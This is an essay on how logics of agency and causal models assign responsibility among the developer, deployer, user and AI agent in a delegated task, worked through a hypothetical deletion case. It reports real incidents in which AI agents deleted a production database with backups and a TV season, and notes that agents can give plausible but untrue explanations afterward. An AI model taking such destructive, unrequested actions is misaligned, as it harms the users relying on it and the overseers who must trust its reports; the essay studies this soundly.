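# Attributing responsibility in chains of human and AI delegation with logics of agency and causal models

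## The parties to a delegated task and the senses of responsibility

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages, making payments or running commands on a server. When one of those actions does harm, several people and organisations have usually contributed to it. Someone trained the model, someone built it into a product and decided what it could access, and someone gave it the task. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have formal theories of who is responsible for an outcome that several parties produce together, most of them developed before AI agents existed. These theories give exact answers, but different ones. Applying any of them requires a list of the parties, the choices open to each, and a decision about which sense of "responsibility" is meant.

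### From developer to sub-agent

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the usual chain. The developer creates and trains the model. The deployer adapts it to a particular use, and one chain may contain several deployers. The user applies it to a task. The recipient experiences the effects but has no part in producing them. These parties know different things. Developers know the limits and failure modes of their models but not what people will do with them. Users know the task but may be unaware of a failure mode that the developer found long ago. Deployers, who are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, customise the model for the settings in which the harm occurs.

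European law uses the same words differently. Under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*), a "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a "deployer" is a person or body using a system under its authority. The Act's deployer is therefore roughly what Reed and colleagues call the user. Their vocabulary is more useful for questions of responsibility because it distinguishes the party that configures an agent from the person who gives it work. Singapore's regulator, IMDA, notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that one organisation can fill several of the roles, and it also includes the suppliers of platforms and tools in the chain.

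Delegation here means giving another party a task and the authority to carry it out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines it more broadly, so that the delegator also transfers responsibility and accountability. The narrower definition is safer because people argue after an accident about whether responsibility was transferred with the task. AI agents can also delegate. An orchestrating agent may split a job among sub-agents, and the human who started the job may not know which ones it picked. Tomašev and colleagues worry that in long chains of this kind, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass all the way down unchallenged if every agent complies with any request that breaks no hard rule.

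A case from April 2026 involves most of these parties. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, took about nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental companies. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the agent had been working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. The disruption lasted 30 hours, and PocketOS has since recovered its data. Anthropic is the developer, the company behind Cursor is a deployer, and PocketOS is the user. If PocketOS let the agent reach live systems, it was also a deployer.

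Accounts of the incident emphasize different causes. Jer Crane, the founder, blamed the agent and Railway, the cloud host, whose systems wiped the backups along with the database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* traces the start of the failure to the agent's production-level access. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". We need not choose between these accounts, because an event can have many causes. A similar loss came later. In October, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition.

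### Five things "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer quotes in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always said that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. The courts held him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. "Responsible" has a different sense nearly every time Hart uses it. Five senses matter for a delegated task, and four of them are roughly Hart's.

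Causal responsibility is causation. A storm is causally responsible for a shipwreck if it helped to sink the ship, even though it is not to blame. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) deliberately require only that a party be a cause, not the sole or main one. They suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. Several parties can meet this test for the same outcome.

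Blameworthiness also requires control and knowledge. In an example from Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a guest who breaks a vase because a running child knocked him into it has caused the damage but is not to blame. He is also not to blame if he breaks the vase by opening a door that someone had just put it behind, where he could not have expected it. Porter and colleagues add that a blameworthy party must have fallen short of a moral duty, or of the care that people generally owe one another.

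Responsibility for a role or task exists before anything has gone wrong. In another of Hart's examples, two climbers agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, and the second is responsible for the maps from that moment. Companies now write such agreements for AI agents. According to IMDA, PwC Singapore runs a three-agent system for drafting reports in which a named owner answers for the use case, one team advises on risk, another builds and monitors the software, and the end users must review each draft before anyone relies on it. Such assignments can fail. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, mentions tasks that nobody holds, tasks that two parties hold, and tasks that nobody communicated. An AI system can also have tasks, but in the view of Porter and colleagues it cannot have moral or legal duties.

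Answerability is the obligation to give an account. Someone who has driven into a parked car owes its owner an explanation, even if the explanation clears him, for example because the steering failed without warning or he swerved to miss a child. Duff distinguishes answerability from blame because a driver who offers such an excuse still admits that he hit the car. He would escape having to answer only by showing, say, that someone else was driving or that a fit had left him unconscious at the wheel. Once he must answer, he is presumed blameworthy unless he gives a good explanation. AI agents fit badly into this practice. Crane asked the Cursor agent for an explanation after the deletion, and a language model will always supply a plausible one, but Reed and colleagues point out that it need not have any connection with the truth.

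Legal liability means that the law can make a party pay, or punish it. Duff cites an English case in which a man was guilty of being "found drunk in any highway" although police officers had carried him into the street. An employer may have to pay for a wrong that an employee committed at work, and *What's my role?* notes that such vicarious responsibility requires no causal contribution. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, which is right for negligence but too strong as a general rule.

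Confusing these senses causes problems. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, and only the safety driver bore criminal liability. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent but object that liability ended with the person nearest the controls, despite well-documented engineering failures. Ordinary judgement is not a very reliable guide either. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated a human user, an AI and a developer for causality and blame. When the scenario included a developer, ratings of the user fell, significantly so where the AI had a medium degree of agency, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. People may be right to hold one human less responsible when another is involved, but that is a substantive claim about responsibility and needs an argument.

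### The running case

Suppose an employee asks a company's AI agent to clear out old files, and the agent deletes live customer records. Four yes-or-no variables describe what the parties did, and a fifth represents the loss.

| Variable | Party | Value 1 | Value 0 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Developer | trained the agent to stop before irreversible deletions | did not | 0 |
| P | Deployer | switched on an approval step | did not | 0 |
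| U | User | reads approval prompts and rejects bad ones | lets all pass | 0 |
| A | AI agent | attempts the deletion | does not | 1 |
| L | none | the records are gone | the records are safe | 1 |

The loss follows from the other values by a simple rule:

L = A and (not P or not U)

In words, the company loses the records if the agent attempts the deletion and either there is no approval step or the user approves every request without reading it. The safeguard works only if the deployer includes an approval step and the user reads the prompts. U therefore has to represent a habit that the user has whether or not a prompt appears, and in the actual case none appeared.

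This example is simpler than real deployments. It has no sub-agent, backup or cloud host, and real approval steps are not simply on or off. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy reads files without asking but asks before modifying them, and that approval lasts for one session. It also asks before running a shell command, but one approval can hold permanently for the project or the command, so a user's decision may remove a prompt months later. The use of a deletion is more realistic. Tomašev and colleagues use deleting a database as an example of an irreversible task that needs stricter limits than, say, drafting an email, and IMDA recommends human approval before an agent permanently deletes data.

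What the variables leave open is how S bears on A, and there are two ways to fill this in.

On the mechanism reading, the agent does what its training makes it do:

A = not S

An agent with the training stops, and an agent without it goes ahead. One can therefore remove A from the rule, which leaves L = not S and (not P or not U). Only the developer, the deployer and the user make choices, and the developer's choice takes effect through the agent. Porter and colleagues similarly call AI systems non-voluntary actors, which "cannot choose not to act as they do". Commercial practice is similar, but it attributes the agent's conduct to the user instead of the developer. According to *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), the terms of service of coding agents treat what an agent does as an extension of what its user intended, however much the agent did by itself.

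On the chooser reading, the agent has its own choice between A = 1 and A = 0, and training only changes the odds. An agent with the safety training attempts the deletion with probability q₁, and one without it does so with probability q₀, where 0 < q₁ < q₀ < 1. The rule for L is unchanged and does not include S. There are now four parties instead of three. What Reed and colleagues call solution autonomy supports this reading. The user sets the goal, the agent works out the means and revises them as it goes, and the result can surprise everyone earlier in the chain.

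Describing language models' behaviour in terms of probabilities is surely the more accurate approach, since no developer can promise that a trained agent will stop every time. But having probabilities attached to its behaviour does not make the agent a chooser, since the same is true of a loaded die. Treating the agent as a chooser is a further modelling decision, which lists it among the parties and asks the same questions about it as about the others. That decision does not make the agent a moral agent or a fit target for blame, and whether its place in the chain leaves a gap in responsibility is a separate dispute.

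### Two questions about a choice

The formal theories fall into two families. Logicians of agency, who work with stit logic (from "sees to it that") and related game-theoretic models, ask whether a party's choice guaranteed the outcome, whatever the others might do. Some also ask whether the party ever had an option that was certain to prevent the outcome. Researchers who use structural causal models, which are sets of equations that specify how each variable depends on others, ask what would have happened if a party had chosen differently. They change that party's choice, hold fixed whatever the theory says to hold fixed, and work out the result. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, uses such models to define moral responsibility, with a separate condition for what the party believed.

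The two questions can have different answers even in a simple case. Suppose somebody goes out and leaves the front door unlocked, and a burglar who would have given up at a locked door walks in. Leaving the door unlocked didn't guarantee the burglary, because the burglar might have stayed at home, but locking it would have prevented the burglary. We need to know what everybody could have done, including the burglar, to tell whether the burglary was guaranteed, and what this burglar would have done at a locked door to tell whether it would have happened otherwise.

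## What it means to see to it that something happens

Stit logic is a branch of modal logic, the study of possibility and necessity. Its central expression is "i sees to it that φ", where i is a party and φ is any statement. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff began publishing on it in 1988, and with Ming Xu they wrote the standard account, *Facing the Future* (2001). To define precisely a choice that guarantees a result, they needed a model of an open future and of how a choice affects it.

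### Moments, histories and choices

Time in stit logic branches like a tree. Each point in the tree is a moment, with one past and many possible futures. A history is one complete path through the tree, so many histories can pass through the same moment. What the parties do partly determines which of them turns out to be real. A statement such as "the records will be lost" is therefore true or false only relative to a moment and a history. If it is true on every history through a moment, it is "settled true" at that moment, and nothing anyone does from then on can change it.

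To act is to rule out some of the histories. In an example from *Where Responsibility Takes You* (Canavotto 2020), Alice picks the ace of spades from 52 cards lying face up. Her choice excludes every history on which she holds a different card, but leaves open which card her opponent will take. Formally, a party's choices at a moment partition the histories through that moment into cells, with each history in exactly one cell. The party picks a cell, but cannot pick a single history inside it. It also cannot choose now between two histories that separate only later.

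Take the running case at a moment when the developer has already shipped the agent without the safety training (S = 0). On the mechanism reading the agent is then certain to attempt the deletion. The deployer and the user each have one choice left, which gives four histories:

| | U = 1: user reads prompts | U = 0: user lets all pass |
|---|---|---|
| **P = 1: approval step on** | safe | lost |
| **P = 0: approval step off** | lost | lost (what happened) |

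The deployer chooses a row and the user chooses a column. Neither of them can choose a single square.

### The positive and the negative condition

The basic stit operator, [i]φ, is named after the logician Brian Chellas. At a given moment and history, [i]φ is true if φ is true on every history in the cell that i has chosen. Naumov and Tao (2023) point out in *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games* that, under this definition, everybody sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4, since that is true whatever anyone chooses. This consequence is a problem for a theory of responsibility, though it is harmless in a logic.

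Deliberative stit, or dstit, removes the problem. Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, give it two conditions:

- **Positive condition:** φ is true on every history in the cell that i has chosen.
- **Negative condition:** φ is false on at least one history through the same moment.

In symbols, dstit is [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ, where □φ means that φ is settled true. The "d", for "deliberative", is a little misleading. Ramírez Abarca explains in *Logics of Responsibility* (2023) that a deliberative choice in this sense need not be deliberate, or even conscious. The word goes back to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate only about what could be otherwise.

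The deployer chose the bottom row, where both histories end in loss, so the positive condition holds. The records survive in the top left square, so the negative condition holds too. The deployer therefore sees to it that the records are lost. The user chose the right-hand column, where both histories also end in loss, and the top left square again meets the negative condition, so the user sees to it as well. Two parties can each see to the same result. *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit* (Sergot 2021) gives another example, in which either of two buttons detonates a bomb and two people press both.

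The developer does not see to the loss. At this moment it has no choice left, so its only cell contains all four histories and it guarantees only what was already settled. Even when it had a choice, leaving out the safety training did not guarantee the loss, because there was still a history on which the deployer and the user would catch the deletion. The developer could have guaranteed that the records were safe, but being able to prevent the loss is not the same as seeing to it.

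### Groups

A group's choice is the set of histories that all its members' choices allow. If the deployer picks the bottom row and the user picks the right-hand column, together they have picked the square where the two meet. A group sees to it that φ if φ is true on every history in the group's choice and was not already settled.

Adding members to a group can only shrink the overlap, so if a group sees to a result, every group that contains it does too. For example, if the deployer and the user together see to the loss, then so do the deployer, the user and the office cleaner. For this reason Sergot looks at minimal groups, which see to the result but would no longer do so if any one member were removed. Anyone who belongs to at least one minimal group is a contributor, and everybody else is a "mere bystander", a term from Belnap and Perloff.

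Naumov and Tao illustrate this with an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 50 kilograms are enough to kill the fish, each company sees to it that the fish die. If it takes 80, only A does. If it takes 120, neither does alone, but the two do together. In the 80-kilogram case, Sergot's definition makes B a bystander, which is strange because B also polluted the river.

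Canavotto cites a proof by Andreas Herzig and François Schwarzentruber that, for group stit with three or more parties, no algorithm can decide for every formula whether some model makes it true. One can still check a particular finite case by going through its cells.

### Why the parties must be independent

Stit theory assumes independence of agents, which means that no agent's choice at a moment can rule out another agent's choice at the same moment. Every combination of choices must occur on some history. Sergot describes a situation that violates this assumption, in which either of two people can move but they cannot both move at once.

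He quotes two reasons for the assumption. Xu argues that an option is a real alternative for someone only if taking it is exclusively up to them. Belnap and Perloff argue from causation that one party's choice can limit another's options only if it comes earlier, so simultaneous choices cannot interfere with each other.

The assumption also has a practical purpose, since the theory gives absurd results without it. In another of Sergot's examples, a man may jump to his death from a tall building, and an onlooker may scream, but only if he jumps. If both choices belong to one moment, the man dies on every history on which the onlooker screams, so the theory implies that the onlooker sees to the man's death by screaming. Putting the jump first removes the problem, because the death is already settled when the onlooker screams. However, Sergot does not think independence should always hold, since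 people often treat a sequence of actions as simultaneous for convenience.

In the running case, the deployer and the user are independent because the user has habit U whether or not prompts appear. A developer and a mechanical agent could not be independent at the same moment, because if A = not S, the developer's choice leaves the agent only one option.

### Making the agent a party

Suppose instead that the agent chooses whether to attempt the deletion. If the deployer, the user and the agent all choose at the same moment, there are eight histories. For each party and group, the table below shows whether the records could still survive, given what that party or group did. The negative condition holds throughout, since both models have a history on which the records survive. A "no" therefore means that the party or group sees to the loss.

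| Party or group | Choice held fixed | Could the records survive? Agent as mechanism | Could the records survive? Agent as chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | P = 0 | No | Yes, if A = 0 |
| User | U = 0 | No | Yes, if A = 0 |
| Agent | A = 1 | Not a party | Yes, if P = 1 and U = 1 |
| Deployer and user | P = 0, U = 0 | No | Yes, if A = 0 |
| Agent and deployer | A = 1, P = 0 | Not applicable | No |
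| Agent and user | A = 1, U = 0 | Not applicable | No |
| All three | A = 1, P = 0, U = 0 | Not applicable | No |

If we treat the agent as a chooser, no single party sees to the loss, and neither do the deployer and the user together. A group sees to it if and only if it contains the agent and at least one of the two humans.

Treating the AI agent as a chooser therefore changes the verdict on the humans. In both models, the deployer switched off the same approval step, the user had the same bad habit, and the same records disappeared. Yet the deployer and the user each saw to the loss if the AI agent is treated as a mechanism, and neither did if it is treated as a chooser. If being responsible for an outcome meant seeing to it, a company could reduce its responsibility by describing its software as an agent that makes choices.

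Who sees to the loss also depends on when each party chooses. The table treats all three choices as simultaneous, as in a game where nobody can see the others' moves. In a real deployment, the agent usually acts last. By then the lack of an approval step is settled, so attempting the deletion guarantees the loss and holding back would have avoided it. The agent alone therefore sees to the loss. The two humans do not see to it, even jointly, because the agent could still have held back after they chose.

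### Mechanism, chooser or loaded die

Stit logic allows for artificial agents. Ramírez Abarca includes computer programs and robots among the agents his theory covers, and he doesn't require a choice to be conscious. Raising his arm without thinking about it still counts as one of his available choices. Engineers also find it natural to describe AI systems this way. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) start from the usual model of a system that learns by reward, in which the system picks an action in each state and chance determines the next. They translate this into a stit model, where the actions become choices, and then ask what the system ought to see to.

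Their framework also supplies an argument against treating the AI agent as a chooser. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Once the policy is fixed, the system has nothing left to choose and the model becomes a Markov chain, in which only chance determines what happens next. If shipping an AI agent amounts to fixing its policy, then the choosing was over before the deployer and the user became involved. Xu's requirement supports the same conclusion, since it is hard to maintain that an attempted deletion was exclusively up to the agent when somebody else's training set the odds. A defender of the chooser reading can correctly reply that upbringing shifts the odds for humans too, but developers select an agent's training and sell the result, which no one does with a person's upbringing.

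Makarova and Abbas consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a shipped agent is more like a loaded die. It attempts the deletion with probability q₀, and we don't count it as a party. The histories are the same eight as before, but only the deployer and the user have choices. Their choices together still leave open a history on which the agent does nothing, so no party or group of parties sees to the loss. Naumov and Tao observe that one can always replace chance with an extra player, whom they call Goddess, without changing the game. Treating the agent as a die therefore differs from treating it as a chooser only in whether we list it among the parties.

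The die seems to me the most accurate of the three descriptions of a shipped language model, and it is the one for which plain stit is least useful.

### Is a guarantee too much to ask?

This problem also arises without AI. In Canavotto's central example, Alice shoots Dan dead while Beth, who could have knocked Alice's arm aside, is petrified with fear. Because Beth could have intervened, Alice's choice did not guarantee Dan's death, so in stit logic Alice did not see to it that he died, a conclusion no jury would accept. Chance can also keep a choice from guaranteeing its result. In one of Sergot's examples, someone throws a vase out of a window and it breaks, but because it might not have broken, stit logic implies that nobody broke it.

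One remedy is to include the probability in the result. In Makarova and Abbas's logic, what a system ought to bring about can be a probability, such as at least an even chance of reaching its goal. Suppose the agent acts randomly, with fixed probabilities. With the approval step off, the probability that the records are lost is q₀ whatever the user's habits are, and with both safeguards working it is zero. The deployer and the user therefore each see to it that the records face a risk of q₀. It is reasonable to hold them responsible for that risk, but they would be equally responsible for it on a day when the agent left the records alone.

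Another approach looks at attempts. In Jan Broersen's probabilistic version of stit, a party attempts something when it picks the option it believes is most likely to bring it about. This works well for someone who shoots to kill and misses, but it is less useful for a deployer who never thought about the approval step and was not attempting to lose anything.

Alexandru Baltag, Ilaria Canavotto and Sonja Smets change the theory more deeply, in work presented in Canavotto's dissertation. They label actions by type, such as "Alice's shooting Dan", and add a relation of opposing, which holds when one action interferes with another. An action's expected result is what would happen if nothing interfered with it. Dan's death is the expected result of Alice's shot, even though Beth could have prevented it, so the shot is a potential cause. To find the actual causes among the potential ones, they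 use two tests from law. Under the but-for test, an action is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Under the NESS test, which Porter and colleagues suggest for causal responsibility, an action is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome.

This gives the right answer about Alice and, if we treat the agent as a chooser, a plausible one about the agent in the running case. The agent's attempt would delete the records if nobody interfered, and without the attempt they would have survived. The answer about the two humans is less clear. Both pass the NESS test, because once the agent makes its attempt, a missing approval step or a careless user is enough for a loss. But leaving a safeguard off looks more like Beth's standing still than like Alice's shot, and Canavotto does not count Beth's inaction as a potential cause. The refinement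 therefore seems better at identifying who acted than who failed to intervene. Much depends on which actions the modeller says oppose which, and Canavotto accepts that people may disagree about this.

Sergot's own proposal, "chancy" stit, requires a weaker guarantee. The outcome must actually have happened, and the party's choice must have guaranteed that it remained possible, whatever the other parties did. The parties together must also have been able to exclude the outcome. If the agent is treated as a loaded die, both humans meet this standard. The deployer kept the loss possible whatever the user did by switching off the approval step, and the user's carelessness kept it possible whatever the deployer did. With both safeguards working, the loss would have been impossible. Unlike the probabilistic version, chancy stit makes both humans responsible for the loss itself. But on the chooser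 reading, the agent is also a party, and the parties' choices together fix the outcome. No chance remains, so chancy stit gives the same verdicts as ordinary stit.

In *Responsibility in NonProbabilistic STIT*, Streit compares several proposed definitions of responsibility in stit. He shows that they rest on different background assumptions about probability and finds counterexamples to each. He doubts that examples can decide between such definitions.

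Sergot's notion of a contributor depends less on how we model the agent. If the agent is a mechanism, or if it is a loaded die and we use chancy stit, the deployer and the user are each a minimal group on their own. If it is a chooser, each of them forms a minimal group with the agent. As long as the choices count as simultaneous, both humans are contributors in all three models, and the choice of model affects only whether either of them brought about the loss alone.

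## Acting through another party

An old legal maxim, *qui facit per alium facit per se*, holds that whoever acts through another acts personally. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, explain how it led Chellas to propose an axiom for the logic of agency, which he called Q. If Sx A means that x sees to it that A, then Q is:

Sx Sy A → Sx A

In words, if x sees to it that y sees to it that A, then x sees to it that A. In the running case, if the AI agent is a chooser and acts last, it alone sees to the loss. With Q, the deployer and the user would also see to the loss, provided that they see to it that the agent does. But in standard stit logic, nobody ever sees to it that another party sees to anything.

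### Why the premise of Q is never true

Suppose that x and y are different parties, and that at some moment x deliberatively sees to it that y deliberatively sees to it that A.

1. By the positive condition for x, "y sees to it that A" is true on every history in the cell that x has chosen.
2. By independence, x's cell overlaps with every one of y's cells. Take any of y's cells and a history in the overlap.
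3. On that history y sees to it that A, so A is true on every history in that cell of y's.
4. The same goes for all of y's cells, and between them they contain every history through the moment. A is therefore settled true.
5. The negative condition for y requires a history through the moment on which A is false, which contradicts step 4.

Norman and Reed credit Chellas with showing that nested statements of this kind are always false in Belnap and Perloff's theory. Chellas's own operator has no negative condition, so with that operator the argument stops at step 4. One party can then see to it that another sees to a result, but only if the result was inevitable. Q is true in both versions, but it never applies to a result that was still open.

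The problem remains when the user gives an instruction now and the agent acts later, even though independence applies only to choices made at the same moment. Lorini and Sartor (2014) prove this in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*. A party cannot choose now between histories that separate only later, so any choice of x's that leads to some next moment leaves open every history through that moment. If the choice also guarantees that y will then see to it that A, A must be true on all of those histories, and the negative condition fails again. The proof doesn't require x and y to be different, so in stit logic nobody can see to it today that they themselves will deliberatively see to something tomorrow.

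Lorini and Sartor think the logic is right about this, since a choice that somebody else has already guaranteed is no longer a choice. Older logics of "bringing it about", by Pörn and Elgesem, do allow nesting, but Lorini and Sartor object that these logics cannot represent time. Anyone who wants to keep the legal maxim must therefore either give up the stit conditions or find something weaker that a delegator can guarantee.

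### Giving up the stit conditions

Norman and Reed drop the conditions. In their logic, Sx A means that x is responsible for a state of affairs A, and Tx α means that x is responsible for the performance of an action α, whoever performs it. Neither operator refers to cells of histories. Responsibility still implies success, so Sx A implies A, but nobody is responsible for logical truths merely because they are true. One party can now be responsible for a different party's being responsible for A, written Sx Sy A, which gives Q a role.

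For states of affairs, Norman and Reed hardly need Q as a separate axiom. Another of their rules makes a party responsible for "A and B" exactly when it is responsible for A and responsible for B. Together with their rule for equivalent statements, this makes a party responsible for whatever follows logically from something it is responsible for. Since Sy A implies A, Q follows. But the rule for "A and B" has odd results. Suppose it was settled long ago that the customer records have no backup. In Norman and Reed's logic, anyone responsible for the records being gone and there being no backup is also responsible for there being no backup, whereas in stit logic a deployer can see to it that both are true without seeing to it that there is no backup.

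Their account of delegation is more interesting than the axiom. Suppose x has to submit a report but has no time, and tells a subordinate, y, to take care of it. The instruction commits y to the task. If y then satisfies it "whole-heartedly", a notion from Charles Hamblin's work on imperatives, x is responsible for y's being responsible for the report and therefore, by Q, x is responsible for the report. Whole-hearted satisfaction means that y adopts a strategy for doing as instructed and follows it, so submitting the report by accident doesn't count.

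To test this on a longer chain, suppose the user in the running case asks the AI agent to clear out old files, and the agent gives the job to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent whole-heartedly does it, the agent is responsible for the sub-agent's being responsible, and so for the job. The agent has then satisfied the user's instruction, so by the same reasoning the user is responsible too, while the agent and sub-agent remain responsible.

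A delegator can also forbid further delegation. Norman and Reed see no single act of "delegating" to ban, since people can delegate by a request, a command or a hint. They instead add a condition on the result, requiring that y be responsible for the task but not for anybody else's being responsible for it. If the agent recruits a sub-agent, it has not whole-heartedly satisfied the instruction. The derivation then stops at the agent and doesn't reach the user.

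An orchestrating agent may also tell a group of sub-agents that one of them must make a backup. If this means only that at least one of them is to be responsible, and nobody makes the backup, no particular sub-agent has failed. Norman and Reed therefore propose that each member of the group is responsible for at least one member's being responsible. They also define a stronger form of joint responsibility. If Alice and John must both submit their timesheets, each is also responsible for the other's being responsible, which standard stit rules out.

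The user asked the agent to clear out old files, not live customer records. Norman and Reed's derivation makes the user responsible for the clear-out but not for the loss of the records, because they deliberately leave the connection between actions and their consequences out of the logic. When they discuss a plane crash caused by a failure in an automated control system, they say that blaming the manufacturer requires a separate model of causality.

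They come closer to the loss when they add time. Their operator F means "at some point in a possible future". Suppose that a mental health consultant releases a patient, who goes home and murders his family. Norman and Reed consider two axioms:

- **Weaker:** Sx F Sy A → Sx F A. The consultant is responsible for its being possible that the family is murdered.
- **Stronger:** Sx F Sy A → F Sx A. It is possible that the consultant will be responsible for the murders.

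Norman and Reed accept the weaker axiom, which fits a charge of negligence, and reject the stronger one, which would support something like a charge of murder. This seems right for the consultant but too lenient for someone who hires a killer. Their logic can handle the hired killer separately, because he whole-heartedly did as he was told and Q then applies to his client. The user in the running case is between the two, having given an instruction, like the client, but never having asked for what happened, like the consultant. Norman and Reed's logic treats the user like the consultant, as responsible at most for the possibility of the loss.

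That responsibility also passes up a chain without weakening. A possible future of a possible future is itself a possible future, so a user ten links above the deletion has the same responsibility as one directly above it.

Norman and Reed's *A Logic of Delegation* is about delegating responsibility, whereas other logics of delegation are about transferring control. *Reasoning About the Transfer of Control* (2014) explicitly draws this contrast between its own subject and theirs. Transfer of control is a good technical description of a deployer giving an AI agent write access to a database. But Norman and Reed object that an earlier control-based model does not cover responsibility across delegation.

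### Influence

Lorini and Sartor keep the stit conditions and weaken what the delegator guarantees. On their definition, i influences j to bring about φ if i sees to it that, at the next moment, j will deliberatively see to it that φ if j chooses rationally. In symbols, where X means "at the next moment":

[i infl j]φ = [i] X (j chooses rationally → j deliberatively sees to it that φ)

"Rationally" here means only "in accordance with j's own preferences". In their example, two people take turns choosing from an apple, a banana and a pear. The second person likes apples best and pears least. If the first person eats the apple, the second can still eat either remaining fruit, but the only rational choice is the banana. The first person has therefore influenced the second to eat the banana. The second person could have eaten the pear, so the negative condition holds and eating the banana is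 still the second person's own action.

They also define strong influence, which further requires that i had some alternative action after which j would not rationally have brought about φ. The first fruit-eater meets this condition too, because if they had left the apple, the second person would have eaten that instead.

This definition brings the humans in the running case back into the analysis. Suppose for now that training fixes the AI agent's preferences, so that an agent without the safety training has only one rational choice, to attempt the deletion. The developer acts first, then the deployer and the user, and finally the agent. If we allow an extra time step for the developer, the verdicts on strong influence are as follows.

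| Party | Choice | Strongly influences the agent to attempt the deletion? | Strongly influences the agent to bring about the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | S = 0 | Yes | No, because P = 1 and U = 1 would still save the records |
| Deployer | P = 0 | No, the agent would attempt it anyway | Yes |
| User | U = 0 | No, the agent would attempt it anyway | Yes |

The word "influence" fits the developer better than the other two. Lorini and Sartor explain influence as changing someone's options or incentives so that they prefer a different choice. Turning off the approval step ensured that an attempt that could have failed would succeed, but it did not change what the agent preferred to do. The formula still counts this as influence, so it covers people who enable an action as well as people who induce it. That may be an advantage for assigning responsibility.

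*Influence and Responsibility* (Lorini and Sartor 2015) uses influence to define a type of responsibility that a party has when it causes a "primary violation" by another, and compares it to the responsibility of an accomplice. This definition is hard to apply when the other party is an AI agent, because if AI systems cannot have duties, as Porter and colleagues maintain, the agent has no duty to violate. Counting a broken operating rule as a violation would suit Lorini and Sartor's aim of governing systems of many agents, but a deployer's responsibility would then depend on whether somebody had written the rule down.

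Parties can also be responsible for influence they failed to exert. *The ethics of controllability as influenceability* (Sartor and Lorini, 2021) extends the analysis to control over whether the actions of other parties, including artificial agents, promote or damage what is valuable. If the deployer could have influenced the agent to spare the live records, it is natural to say that the deployer had control over the deletion and is responsible for not using that control. There should be an exception when using the control would have sacrificed something more important. For example, a hospital may be right to let an AI agent call the emergency team without approval, even if this sometimes results in a false alarm.

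Norman and Reed are more reluctant to hold an agent responsible for what it did not prevent. In one example, Autumn Jane makes sure that it isn't her responsibility to stop people throwing mud pies at her. Norman and Reed do not consider her responsible if someone then throws one, provided she did nothing else to encourage it. The example is harmless because Jane is also the victim. A deployer who makes sure that preventing deletions is somebody else's job exposes its customers' records to the risk, and the argument from control is much more persuasive in that case.

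### Does influence compose?

In the longer chain, the user might influence the agent to influence the sub-agent to delete the records. Lorini and Sartor prove that a nested statement like this can be true. They also prove that it amounts to the user influencing the agent to ensure that, one moment later, the sub-agent will delete the records if it chooses rationally. The user's choice therefore guarantees the deletion if both the agent and the sub-agent are rational. The agent must also have been able not to influence the sub-agent. Software that forwards every message unchanged has no such alternative, so it doesn't qualify as a link in the chain.

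The user can influence the agent, and the agent can influence the sub-agent, without the two influences forming a chain. Suppose the user asks for more free disk space. The agent can compress old files or tell the sub-agent to delete records, and it has no preference between the two. It chooses the second, and the sub-agent obeys. The user influenced the agent to free up space, and the agent influenced the sub-agent to delete records. But the user did not influence the agent to have anything deleted, since compressing the files would have been just as rational. The more options an instruction leaves open, the less of the result we can attribute to the user in this way. This is uncomfortable, because giving a vague instruction to an agent with access to live data is itself careless.

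### When the delegate is unreliable

The definition of influence covers only what the delegate will do if it chooses rationally. A user can therefore count as having influenced an agent to spare the records even if the agent then deletes them. This would be a minor oddity if AI agents almost always chose rationally, but it isn't clear what choosing rationally means for them. Lorini and Sartor acknowledge that their logic doesn't specify how a party's preferences over outcomes determine which of its choices are rational, so the modeller has to decide.

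We could assume that the AI agent prefers to do what the user asked. Deleting live records was then irrational, and nobody influenced the agent to do it. Alternatively, we could model the agent as a chooser with fixed odds and count as rational every choice it has some chance of making. Deleting is then not the only rational choice, so again nobody influenced the agent to delete, even if it does so 99 times out of 100. Under either option, the table above no longer holds, because it assumed that an agent without the safety training has only one rational choice. Norman and Reed's account has a similar problem. If an unreliable agent does the right thing by luck, it hasn't satisfied the instruction whole-heartedly, and the user doesn't become responsible even for the task.

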